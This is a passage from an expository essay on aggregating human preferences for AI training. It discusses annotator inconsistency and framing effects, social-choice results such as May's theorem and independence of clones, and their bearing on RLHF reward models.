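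Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on some constructed preferences, such as the weak preference of an annotator who prefers response A to response B in 75 per cent of contexts. They object to training on variation that depends on features a model should not learn from, such as surface wording or the order of the options.

### Wording effects in AI training data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find seven pairs of prompts rated by the same annotators. One researcher judged that the prompts in three pairs made equivalent requests, and that in the other four pairs one prompt was more harmful.

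The three equivalent pairs produced 281 observations, each consisting of one annotator's ratings of both prompts. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the equivalent request.

| Subject of the pair | Annotators | Average, first prompt | Average, second prompt | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
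|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating reactor safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in the group's average. More than a fifth of annotators rated the two app prompts very differently, but the average moved by only 1.1 points because the changes largely cancelled out. The shift for the reactor pair is large, but both averages are above 50, the level at which Ghafouri and colleagues count a rating as a judgment of harm. The averages therefore give no reason to think the shift would reverse a majority verdict.

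The pairs are also probably not strictly equivalent. One Goldman Sachs prompt asks which degrees are most common among senior executives, and the other asks where the chief executive went to college, which is a different question, though equally harmless. One reactor prompt involves ignoring alarms, while the other involves suppressing automatic shutdown. One of the app prompts rules out exploiting the weaknesses, and the other asks for detailed steps. An annotator could have reason to rate the two prompts in any of these pairs differently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that judging equivalence requires interpretation and that independent checks would strengthen the result.

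PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so we cannot tell how much the same annotators' ratings would have varied through random error if the wording had stayed the same. The data are also ratings, whereas standard RLHF uses comparisons between responses, and a large change in a rating may not reverse a comparison.

A follow-up survey of 15 people does little to settle the matter. Each participant rated both prompts in two pairs, and the average rating differed between wordings by a mean of 17.7 points. The difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants, about 13 per cent, gave ratings at least 15 points apart on equivalent prompts.

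Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This result does not measure the effect of wording. For each annotator, they measured how widely ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones may therefore count as inconsistent.

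Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five annotators. When they drew only from the half with lower inconsistency scores, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts, which they report as 18.6 per cent without showing the calculation. This half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter favours stricter annotators. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators can change verdicts. It remains an open question, as the researchers say, whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

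### Ratings that change over time

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language model replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person had rated the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because the wording was unchanged, these cases show instability over time rather than dependence on framing.

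The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in carrying out the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They based this on whether they could imagine someone having a stable preference about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Because they selected cases where the ratings disagreed, the breakdown does not show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

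### Inattention and models of noise

Careless annotators could produce many of these results even if they have opinions and their preferences are not constructed. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain. The reply is more convincing for the reactor pair than for the app pair. Careless ratings should scatter under both wordings, so they do not readily explain a 15-point drop in the average for one of them. Carelessness remains a plausible explanation for the app pair, where the average hardly moved.

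A statistician might object instead that better noise models can deal with the problem. A reward model can already allow for some annotators being less reliable or some items being harder to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a single noise term would treat responses that contain no information the same as responses that are informative for a given wording. Developers should discard the first kind but may be able to use the second. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgments, which ordinary noise models do not account for. However, their evidence for this comes from the measure of variation within themes, so it does not show that changes of wording make people more permissive.

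A noise model also cannot establish the true level of support when the wording changes people's answers. It can estimate the difference between two wordings if the data cover both. But if support is 60 per cent under one wording and 40 per cent under the other, the data are compatible with a true figure of 60, 40, or something in between. Someone has to decide which wording counts as neutral, or how to combine the two.

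Testing for these problems need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, and calculate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. For more important datasets, they also suggest writing equivalent versions of 10 to 15 per cent of items. Giving the versions to different annotators requires no extra ratings, though writing equivalent versions takes skill.

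### Why a voting rule cannot correct the answers

Suppose 100 people vote on two policies, x and y. Under one wording, 60 vote for x and 40 for y, and under an equivalent wording the numbers are the other way round. Majority rule then reverses its decision, as it did in the vote on the health assistant. May's theorem implies that every other rule meeting his conditions does the same, and the reason takes only a few steps:

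1. By anonymity, only the number of votes for each policy matters.
2. With 50 votes each, reversing every vote leaves the totals unchanged. Equal treatment of the two policies (neutrality) therefore requires a tie.
3. One more vote for x breaks the tie and further votes cannot hurt it (positive responsiveness), so x wins with 51 votes and still wins with 60.
4. By neutrality, y also wins with 60 votes.

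A developer could prevent this reversal by giving up one of the conditions, but each alternative has a drawback. Without neutrality, the developer could use a rule that keeps y unless two-thirds vote for x. The result would be y under both wordings, but only because the developer had made y the default. A change of wording that lowered support for x from 70 to 60 per cent would still reverse the decision.

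Without positive responsiveness, the rule could result in a tie unless one policy had more than 60 votes. Both wordings would then produce a tie, and the developer would still have no policy.

Giving up anonymity would let the developer give some people's answers more weight than others'. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to give unreliable annotators less weight in training. This could help if those annotators are answering at random. But the study's results show the risk, since leaving out the more variable annotators also left out many of the more permissive ones.

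### What a larger sample can fix

Random error alone does not reverse the majority in a large vote. If one person in ten accidentally marks the wrong option, 60 per cent support will appear as about 58 per cent, because 10 per cent of each side moves to the other. A small sample may still give the wrong majority by chance, but a developer can reduce that risk by asking more people.

A shift caused by wording does not shrink as the number of respondents grows. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would support a policy under one wording and 40 per cent under another, and the developer gives each wording to a separate random sample. With 25 people in each sample, the two votes will produce opposite majorities about 74 per cent of the time. With 101 people in each, they will do so about 96 per cent of the time, because larger samples measure support under each wording more precisely.

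What the developer should do instead depends on why the answers change. In a hypothetical vote of 1,000 people, 700 have settled opinions, which split 360 to 340 in favour of a policy. The other 300 have no opinion, and their votes depend on the wording. If 240 of them vote for the policy under one wording and 40 under the other, total support falls from 600 to 400. If all 300 chose a "no opinion" option, the policy would have the same 360 to 340 majority under both wordings.

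If those 300 people instead have constructed preferences, they may care about the policy and see relevant considerations on both sides. A "no opinion" option would not remove their votes unless they chose it, and a developer who discarded those votes anyway would exclude people with a real interest in the decision.

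## Combining answers given under different wordings

A rule that takes one answer per person cannot separate the effect of the wording from a real difference of opinion. A developer who tries several wordings can record the wording used for each answer and then has more ways to combine the answers, but these methods can give different results.

Suppose 100 people choose between two policies for an AI system, X and Y, under two equivalent wordings of the question. Forty people choose X under both wordings and 35 choose Y under both. The other 25 are switchers, who choose X under wording 1 and Y under wording 2.

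| How the developer combines the answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Use wording 1 only | X wins by 65 to 35 |
| Use wording 2 only | Y wins by 60 to 40 |
| Assign wordings at random, with equal chances | X gets 52.5% on average |
| Assign wordings at random, with a 70% chance of wording 2 | X gets 47.5% on average |
| Drop the switchers | X wins by 40 to 35 |
| Require more than 50 people who choose the same policy under both wordings | No verdict |

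### Recording the frame

In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) treat a choice as depending on a set of available options, A, and a frame, f. Their "extended choice function", c, gives the option a person picks for each pair (A, f). For a switcher, c({X, Y}, wording 1) = X and c({X, Y}, wording 2) = Y.

Salant and Rubinstein give the order of candidates on a ballot as an example of a frame. Information relevant to the choice does not count as a frame.

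Choices that follow a fixed rule can look like indifference if the record leaves out the frame. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's models, a person gives each option a fixed weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that option, and picks the option with the highest result. Suppose tea has a weight of 2 and coffee a weight of 1. The person picks tea when each has one advertisement, but picks coffee, by 3 to 2, when coffee has three and tea has one. A record of the drinks without the advertisements would show only that the person sometimes picks each.

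If a developer collects half the votes under each of two wordings and keeps only the combined total, 52.5 per cent support for X could mean that a quarter of the public change their vote with the wording, or that the wording affects nobody. Separate totals for each wording would show a 25-point difference in support in the first case.

### Ranking options by choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to rank options for a person whose choices vary with the frame. They rank x above y (written x P* y) only if the person never chooses y, in any frame, when x is available. In the example, X ranks above Y for 40 people, Y ranks above X for 35, and neither ranks above the other for the switchers.

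P* never produces a cycle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x, and a person had to choose one of the three. They could not choose y with x available, z with y available, or x with z available. That would leave nothing to choose, so the cycle is impossible.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many pairs as possible without contradicting any choice. If another relation ranked x above y where P* did not, it would imply that the person made a mistake in some situation by choosing y when x was available.

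P* is usually incomplete, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked. A single contrary choice in one frame removes a ranking, and testing more frames can remove rankings but never add them. In practice, random error removes still more. Someone who prefers X but marks the wrong option one time in ten would choose X under all ten wordings only about 35 per cent of the time. P* is therefore most informative when framing has little effect, which is when a developer needs it least.

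Bernheim and Rangel's extension to groups does not settle the vote either. They reject an option if everyone's choices unambiguously favour some other option, but neither policy has that unanimous support here. To reach a decision, a developer must add a rule for counting supporters. A cautious rule would require a majority of all 100 people to support one policy under both wordings, but only 40 support X under both and only 35 support Y under both.

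Excluding some frames can reduce the ambiguity. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices made by people who misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although traffic comes from the right. This behavior is not evidence that the visitors want to be hit by a car. If a comprehension test showed that a double negative in wording 2 had confused the switchers, a developer could discard that wording, and X would win by 65 to 35.

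This remedy is not available if people understand both wordings and still answer differently. The developer could ask them which wording to use, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that this adds another choice, which may conflict with the earlier ones. The developer would need a reason to give that choice priority, and asking people whether it should have priority would raise the same problem.

### Inferring preferences from consistent choices

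To sort people into the three groups, a developer could ask everyone the question in both wordings, but answering one version may affect how people answer the other. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show how to estimate the size of each group when each person answers only once.

Their main example has the same proportions as the vote on X and Y. An internet company wants to use customers' data to target advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40 per cent allow it. If they have to opt out, 65 per cent allow it. Goldin and Reck's method has four steps:

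1. The company assigns customers to the two arrangements at random, so that the groups have similar preferences.
2. It assumes that making an option the default never drives anyone away from that option. The 40 per cent who opt in would then also have allowed the use of their data under the other arrangement.
3. By the same reasoning, the 35 per cent who opt out would also have refused if they had needed to opt in. So 75 per cent of customers choose consistently.
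4. It assumes that customers who choose consistently are choosing what they prefer. Of this group, 40/75, or about 53 per cent, prefer to allow the use of their data.

A developer can apply the same steps to the two wordings, with wording 1 in place of the opt-out arrangement. The totals of 65 and 40 per cent for X are enough to recover the groups of 40, 35 and 25.

Step 2 is less secure for wordings than for defaults, because a text about lives lost may push most readers towards a gamble and a few away from it. Suppose 10 of the 100 people switch the opposite way from the rest. The totals of 65 and 40 would then mean that 30 people always choose X, 25 always choose Y, and 35 switch in the usual direction. X's true share among consistent people would be 54.5 per cent (30/55), instead of the estimated 53.3.

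Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring such people always moves the estimate towards 50 per cent, so here the estimate understates X's lead among consistent people. In an earlier paper, *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (2016), they say the estimate is still less biased than an even pool of all answers, which here would put X at 52.5 per cent.

Step 4 can fail too, because people can make the same mistake under every wording. If both texts left out an important risk of policy X, some people might choose X both times and regret it. Consistent answers rule out only mistakes that depend on which of the tested wordings people read.

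### What the switchers prefer

Dropping the switchers excludes a quarter of the public from the vote. Goldin and Reck note that some people would accept this because they think inconsistent choosers have no preference worth counting. If the switchers do have preferences worth counting, they could change the result. X has 40 consistent supporters, so it has a true majority only if more than 10 of the 25 switchers prefer it. The votes alone show only that true support for X lies between 40 and 65 per cent.

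Estimating a single figure for X's support requires an assumption about the switchers. The simplest is that they have the same mix of preferences as everyone else, which Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. About 13 of the 25 switchers would then prefer X, which would put its support among all 100 people at 53.3 per cent.

Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many applications. In the privacy example, more educated customers might be both less willing to share their data and less likely to follow the default. The assumption can also fail when one side cares more about the outcome. If people make the effort to resist a default only when they care, that side will be overrepresented in the consistent group.

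A developer can sometimes test the assumption by changing how carefully people choose without changing what they want, for example by giving some of them more time. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for the privacy example, which also apply to X and Y. Suppose that with more time, support for X is 50 per cent under wording 1 and 45 per cent under wording 2. By the same reasoning as before, 45 people now choose X consistently and 50 choose Y. Of the 20 people who have become consistent, 5 prefer X and 15 prefer Y. Y now leads by 50 to 45, whereas X led by 40 to 35 in the hurried vote, so a developer who dropped the switchers from that vote would have picked the wrong policy.

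Goldin and Reck also applied their method to data on a company pension plan. When new employees had to opt in, 49.1 per cent joined. After the company switched to enrolling them by default, 85.9 per cent took part. On the method's assumptions, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, and 77.7 per cent of those preferred to be in the plan. The estimate for all employees depended on what Goldin and Reck assumed about the inconsistent ones.

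| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to be in the plan |
|---|---|
| None | Between 49.1% and 85.9% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | About 75% |
| They follow it because they have less at stake | 69.2% |

All three specific estimates give a clear majority for joining the plan, so most employees probably wanted to join, whichever assumption is right. The vote on X and Y is much closer. X's share among consistent people is only 53.3 per cent, so a modest difference between them and the switchers would reverse the result.

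### Mixing the wordings

Survey researchers often assign wordings at random and pool the answers. *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* criticises this practice, arguing that the pooled figure generally does not measure anything useful. In the example, 52.5 per cent is not X's support among consistent people, and it would match the share of the public who prefer X only by luck.

Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I Say Depends on How You Ask*, found that the framing of survey statements could change the estimated relationship between people's attitudes and their other characteristics, and in some cases reverse its sign. Randomising the framing can help to address this bias. This is compatible with Goldin and Reck's method, which also needs random assignment. The developer should randomise the wordings but analyse the answers to each one separately before combining them.

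An even mix gives each policy half of the switchers' votes on average, so it has the same expected winner as dropping the switchers. The two methods can differ if a policy needs more than a simple majority. Suppose X needs 60 per cent of the vote and, of 100 people, 48 always choose X, 30 always choose Y and 22 switch. X gets 61.5 per cent if the developer drops the switchers, but an average of 59 per cent from an even mix.

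When few people are asked, the result also depends on who happens to read which wording. If a coin toss assigns a wording to each of the 100 people in the original example, X wins about 79 per cent of the time, Y wins 11 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties. Asking everyone the question in both wordings would avoid this, provided the first answer does not influence the second.

When everyone answers under both wordings, an extension of the reasoning behind May's theorem favours X. It keeps his conditions and adds that the rule must treat the two wordings alike:

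1. Suppose 35 people always choose X, 35 always choose Y, and 30 choose X under wording 1 and Y under wording 2.
2. Exchange X and Y in every answer, then exchange the two wordings. The numbers in each group are the same as before.
3. Exchanging the policies must reverse the verdict, and exchanging the wordings must not affect it. The original verdict must therefore be a tie.
4. Now let five of the switchers choose X under both wordings. This breaks the tie in favour of X, and the groups are now 40, 35 and 25.

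Anyone who accepts May's conditions and still wants Y to win must therefore give wording 2 more weight than wording 1. If wording 2 has weight w, X's expected share is 65 − 25w per cent, which falls below 50 when w is more than 0.6.

A weight of 0.7 could arise without any intention to favour Y. A developer might weight ten texts equally without noticing that seven are variations on wording 2. Bernheim and Rangel raise this problem for the idea of following whatever a person chooses in most frames. They argue that one cannot simply count frames, because anyone can add variations of the same frame. They add that people may choose best in an unusual frame, for example if it is the only one that makes the facts clear.

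If the developer drops people whose answers change with the wording, it doesn't have to set weights, but the result still depends on which wordings it tests. Suppose 40 people chose X under both of the first two wordings and 35 chose Y under both. If 10 of the 40 would choose Y under a third wording, and none of the 35 would change, then adding that wording leaves 30 consistent supporters of X and 35 of Y, so Y wins instead of X.

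Small differences in the weight given to each wording could have large effects on a trained model. If X and Y were two responses in RLHF, weighting the wordings equally would give X a reward about 0.1 points higher than Y's, and giving wording 2 a weight of 70 per cent would put Y ahead by the same amount. When training strongly favours higher reward, even a lead that small can greatly raise the odds of the higher-reward response relative to the other.

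All of these methods require the developer to choose which wordings count, and some also require weights. A developer who will not set weights can require agreement across the chosen wordings, but some questions will then have no answer. That may be tolerable where each user can choose a setting, but less so where a system must behave the same way for everyone, because something other than the vote will determine what it does on those questions.

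### Why the order of options is easier

Averaging over frames is easiest to defend when the frames form a short, complete list and nobody has a reason to favour one of them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Utility Engineering*, a study of language models' preferences. They gave a model two descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer. They then swapped the descriptions, asked again, and combined the counts. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times.

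Some models tended to give the same letter in both orders when they had no clear preference between the descriptions. In such cases, GPT-4o often favoured A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. A model that always answers A picks each description ten times out of twenty, so averaging its answers gives an even split.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference when a prompt has no option for it. In support, they report that averaging over both orders made their fitted utilities considerably better at predicting choices they had held back for testing. This is good evidence that averaging removes a distortion, but weaker evidence of indifference, because a model that could not compare the two descriptions might also keep choosing the same letter.

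The case for weighting each order equally does not depend on that interpretation. Two options can be listed in only two orders, and an option's position has nothing to do with its merits. Averaging the answers from both orders puts each option in each position equally often. A longer list has many more orders, but they are all known, and a developer can sample from them at random.

There is no complete list of the ways a question can be worded. Mazeika and colleagues tested different phrasings, seven languages, and changes to labels, spelling and punctuation. The estimated utilities in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these variations, which suggests that the overall results did not depend much on any of them. But the researchers chose which variations to test, and a strong correlation across many outcomes does not rule out reversals in the ranking of nearly tied outcomes.

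Unlike the two orders, the texts about gains and losses are not a complete set to average over, because other wordings can be equivalent to them. In the vote on the health assistant, the two texts produced 62 and 41 per cent support for direct answers, an average of 51.5 per cent and a narrow majority. A text that gives the numbers of both correct and wrong answers is also equivalent. If 45 per cent supported direct answers after reading it, the average of all three would be 49.3 per cent, no longer a majority. The developer could reasonably argue that this fuller text should count for more than the others, or replace them, but that argument would rest on the quality of the text.

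## How the list of options changes the result

Averaging over orders deals with the position of options on a list, but the developer also has to decide which options to include. Suppose five people choose between two answers, A and B. Three prefer A and two prefer B, so A wins under the Borda rule by 3 points to 2. The developer then adds B′, a near-copy of B with slightly clumsier wording. Everyone ranks B′ just below B.

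| Number of voters | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | B′ |
| 2 | B | B′ | A |

With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B now wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and B′ with 2. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but B's two supporters now put B two places above A, while A's three supporters still put A only one place above B.

The result depends on the small flaw in B′. If everyone were indifferent between B and B′, and the two split the points for their places, A would still win, with 6 points to 4.5 each for B and B′. Adding exact copies can reverse a Borda result when there are three distinct answers, but not when there are only two.

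### Independence of clones

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition, independence of clones, that rules out such reversals. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) restate it in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. A group of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between two of them. A voting rule meets the condition if deleting one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group or whether a particular option outside the group wins. In the example, B and B′ are clones, and deleting B′ makes A the winner instead of B, so the Borda rule fails the condition.

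Plurality rule also fails this criterion, but because a clone can hurt an answer instead of helping it. If four people prefer A and three prefer B, A wins. If a clone, A′, is added and two of A's four supporters like it slightly better than A, B wins with three first places against two each for A and A′.

Tideman's definition identifies clones from the ballots alone, so nobody has to judge how similar two options are. That works only if each voter ranks every option. In RLHF, an annotator usually compares two responses at a time, and different annotators see different pairs, so the developer needs another way to tell which responses are clones.

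### Paraphrases in reward learning

A reward model is sensitive to clones, as the Borda rule is, because under idealised conditions it ranks responses by their Borda scores. That theorem depends on the fact that, at the best fit, the average share of wins the model predicts for each response equals the actual share. Halpern and colleagues derive this equality from the usual way of fitting rewards, the Bradley–Terry model. If the model predicts too few wins for a response on average, raising its reward slightly improves the fit, and lowering it slightly helps if the model predicts too many. No small change can improve the best fit, so the predicted and actual averages must be equal there.

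Ernst Zermelo had already published this equality in 1929, in work on tournaments. The averages are taken over the responses the developer sampled for comparison, with each response counted as often as it occurs. A response's reward therefore depends on the other responses it is compared with, as well as on what people think of it.

Language models often paraphrase themselves, so these competing answers tend to come in clusters. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer annotators see depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, as well as on people's preferences.

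Procaccia and colleagues use an example with three kinds of annotators to prove that standard reward learning is not robust to clones. A case study in the same paper gives simulated annotators the same pattern of tastes, so the descriptions of Paris they compare can illustrate both.

| Share of annotators | Favourite topic | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
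| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

In the theoretical example, annotators usually, but not always, choose the topic they prefer. The odds are 10 to 1 that they pick a topic over the one they rank just below it, and 100 to 1 that they pick their favourite over their last choice. With these odds, romance beats art 64 per cent of the time, art beats food 64 per cent of the time, and food beats romance 55 per cent of the time. The next table shows each description's average win rate, where a comparison with itself or an exact copy counts as an even split.

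| Description | Average wins, one of each | Average wins after copying food |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53% | 51% |
| Art | 50% | 53% |
| Food | 47% | 48% |

Art overtakes romance because the copy of food adds an opponent that art usually beats and romance usually loses to. The same averages result without any copying if the model that writes the descriptions chooses food half the time and each of the other topics a quarter of the time.

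Copying an option can still change the result when developers keep only the majority's answer for each pair, as many do. This amounts to Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their number of majority victories. Before the copying, each topic has one victory, so they tie. Afterwards art has two and no other description has more than one, so art wins.

For the case study, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to act as the annotators. They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The first covered the three topics, and the second added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of the food descriptions. A standard reward model trained on the first dataset gave romance the highest average reward, while one trained on the second gave art the highest.

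The study used one prompt, a language model in place of people, and tastes that the researchers had chosen to produce the effect. It shows that near-copies can change which answer a trained reward model scores highest. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how often this happens in practice, and they add that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such distinct topics.

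### Giving near-copies less weight

A developer can deal with exact copies by merging their data before training. Near-copies are harder, because any cut-off for merging would treat two responses just inside it very differently from two just outside. Procaccia and colleagues instead ask for rewards that change gradually. They represent each response as a point in a space of features, where similar responses lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

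- The new response and the existing one receive rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

This condition is stronger than Tideman's, which concerns only the choice of winner. The stronger condition applies when the data reflect people's true preferences for every pair of options. With less data, a near-copy of an option can supply useful information, so there is less reason to want the rewards to stay the same.

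To meet the definition, Procaccia and colleagues give each response y a weight, w(y). This is the share of the whole space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. They then choose the rewards r that minimise this loss:

− Σ w(y) w(z) p(y over z) log[1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))] + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

The first sum runs over pairs of responses, and p(y over z) is the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred y to z. The second sum, scaled by the positive number λ, stops the rewards from growing without limit. The standard method is the same except that it has no weights.

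Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset has responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The weight of the original at (1, 1) falls to 0.025, and the copy gets about 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the excess shrinks to zero as the copy moves closer to the original.

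The weighted method ranks responses by their average wins, counting each opponent according to its weight. In the Paris example, if the three topics start with equal weights and an exact copy of food is added, food and its copy each get half of food's original weight, so romance stays ahead of art. In the case study, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same average reward with and without the restaurant descriptions.

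### Choosing by lottery

Another approach is to assign each response a probability instead of choosing a single winner. Such an assignment is called a lottery. One lottery beats another if, when a response is drawn from each, more people on average prefer the first lottery's response to the second's. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats.

If one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the vote with five people, it chooses A whether or not B′ is on the list. If there is a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among responses. In the Paris example, it gives romance and food about 42 per cent each and art about 15 per cent. An exact copy of food would share food's 42 per cent and leave the probabilities of the other topics unchanged.

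This kind of lottery suits a language model, which already draws its responses at random. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards such a lottery. They also report that maximal lotteries limit welfare loss well when annotators supply only comparisons.

Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact clones, but an approximate clone can change them, however close the copy is. Suppose the lottery always chooses A, and the developer adds A′, which differs from A by one word. If 51 per cent of people prefer A′ to A, and A′ also beats everything else, the lottery switches completely from A to A′. This does no harm if the word is unimportant, since users still get the same answer. The change can matter more when there is a tie. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, so an even lottery between them is maximal. If the developer then adds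 A′, and people split evenly between A and A′ but 51 per cent prefer A′ to B, no maximal lottery gives B any chance.

### What counts as the same option

The weighted method avoids such jumps, but only relative to a chosen measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues say the guarantee depends on how the developer represents responses as points and measures the distance between them, and on which space of possible responses the developer uses as a reference. The developer no longer has to find and delete duplicates, but does have to specify when two responses are close.

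The choice of similarity measure can decide the winner. In the Paris example, romance leads art as long as food has less than about 42 per cent of the total weight, with the rest divided equally between the other two topics. A measure that gave food 45 per cent instead of 40 would therefore change the winner from romance to art. Procaccia and colleagues tried two reference spaces in their case study, and romance came first under both. This agreement is reassuring for their dataset, but it does not show which measure is right when measures disagree.

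Similar wording also doesn't always mean similar advice. A measure based on spelling would treat "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" as near-copies, but an English answer and its French translation as different options. Measures based on meaning handle these cases better, but someone still has to decide whether, for example, a blunt refusal and a sympathetic one are the same answer.

The philosopher William MacAskill encountered this problem in his work on moral uncertainty, which concerns how people should act when unsure which moral theory is true. He treats the theories as voters, weights each one's vote by its probability, and applies the Borda rule to theories that only rank options. The result then depends on how finely someone divides the options. For example, giving to charity could be one option or two, giving by card and giving by bank transfer.

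MacAskill proposes assigning a measure to the set of options, so that splitting an option also splits its measure. Each option's score is the total measure of the options ranked below it minus the total measure of those ranked above it. The weights in the training method serve the same purpose, with the size of a region of feature space as the measure. Both proposals remove the effect of counting an option twice, and both require a defensible way to measure each option's size.

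The reward model's design partly determines which options count as distinct. A typical reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, then computes a reward from those numbers. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that making the embedding distinguish more responses has a drawback as well as a benefit.

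Their example has three responses, and two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the embedding does not distinguish the first response from the third, the reward model has to predict an even split between them, which is wrong. If the embedding distinguishes all three, a perfect fit is still impossible, because each response would need a reward 0.69 points higher than the next one in the cycle.

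Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error equals the error from distinctions that the embedding discards plus the error from preferences that no single set of rewards can fit. Under mild assumptions, a richer embedding lowers their minimum estimate of the first error and raises their minimum estimate of the second. In tests on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. A developer could choose the size that predicts annotators' preferences best, but accurate prediction does not show that the distinctions the embedding keeps are the ones that ought to matter.

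### Contradicting a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any reward. Developers cannot set each response's reward independently, because a reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple alternative in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and training adjusts only the weights. They prove that, for a wide class of loss functions including the standard one, the resulting model can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. This could not happen with unrestricted rewards, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has a higher Borda score.

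*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how the counterexample works, and the table fills in specific numbers. Each response has two features. Here, 60 per cent of annotators like responses with a high total, and the other 40 per cent want the first feature to be as low as possible.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% |
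|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A and B also have near-copies, which the table leaves out. Everyone prefers C′ to C. The groups disagree about every comparison among A, B and C, and those comparisons affect the fit most because the responses are far apart. The best-fitting reward is about 0.27 times the first feature, with almost no weight on the second. C′ has a lower value than C on the first feature, so it gets a lower reward. Ranking this pair wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss because the two responses are nearly identical.

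The error in this example is small because both groups think C′ is only marginally better. Perfect agreement among many annotators is also unusual. Halpern and colleagues still consider the result important because every standard voting rule respects unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy add that agreement is much more likely when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better than another on all three could then receive a lower reward.

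Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, every rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair can violate a unanimous preference. Their solution builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers responses in order of their Copeland scores and takes the first one that some weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking matches the majority in every pair when some weighted sum can do so. But the method assumes that a weighted sum of the chosen features can reproduce each annotator's ranking.

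Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model may not fix this failure. It can persist even if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. Changing the data instead was more successful. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the two responses in each pair are always the same distance apart, a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences under their assumptions, though it can still contradict majorities. These conditions are idealised, but the result suggests that developers should pay attention to which pairs annotators compare as well as how they answer.

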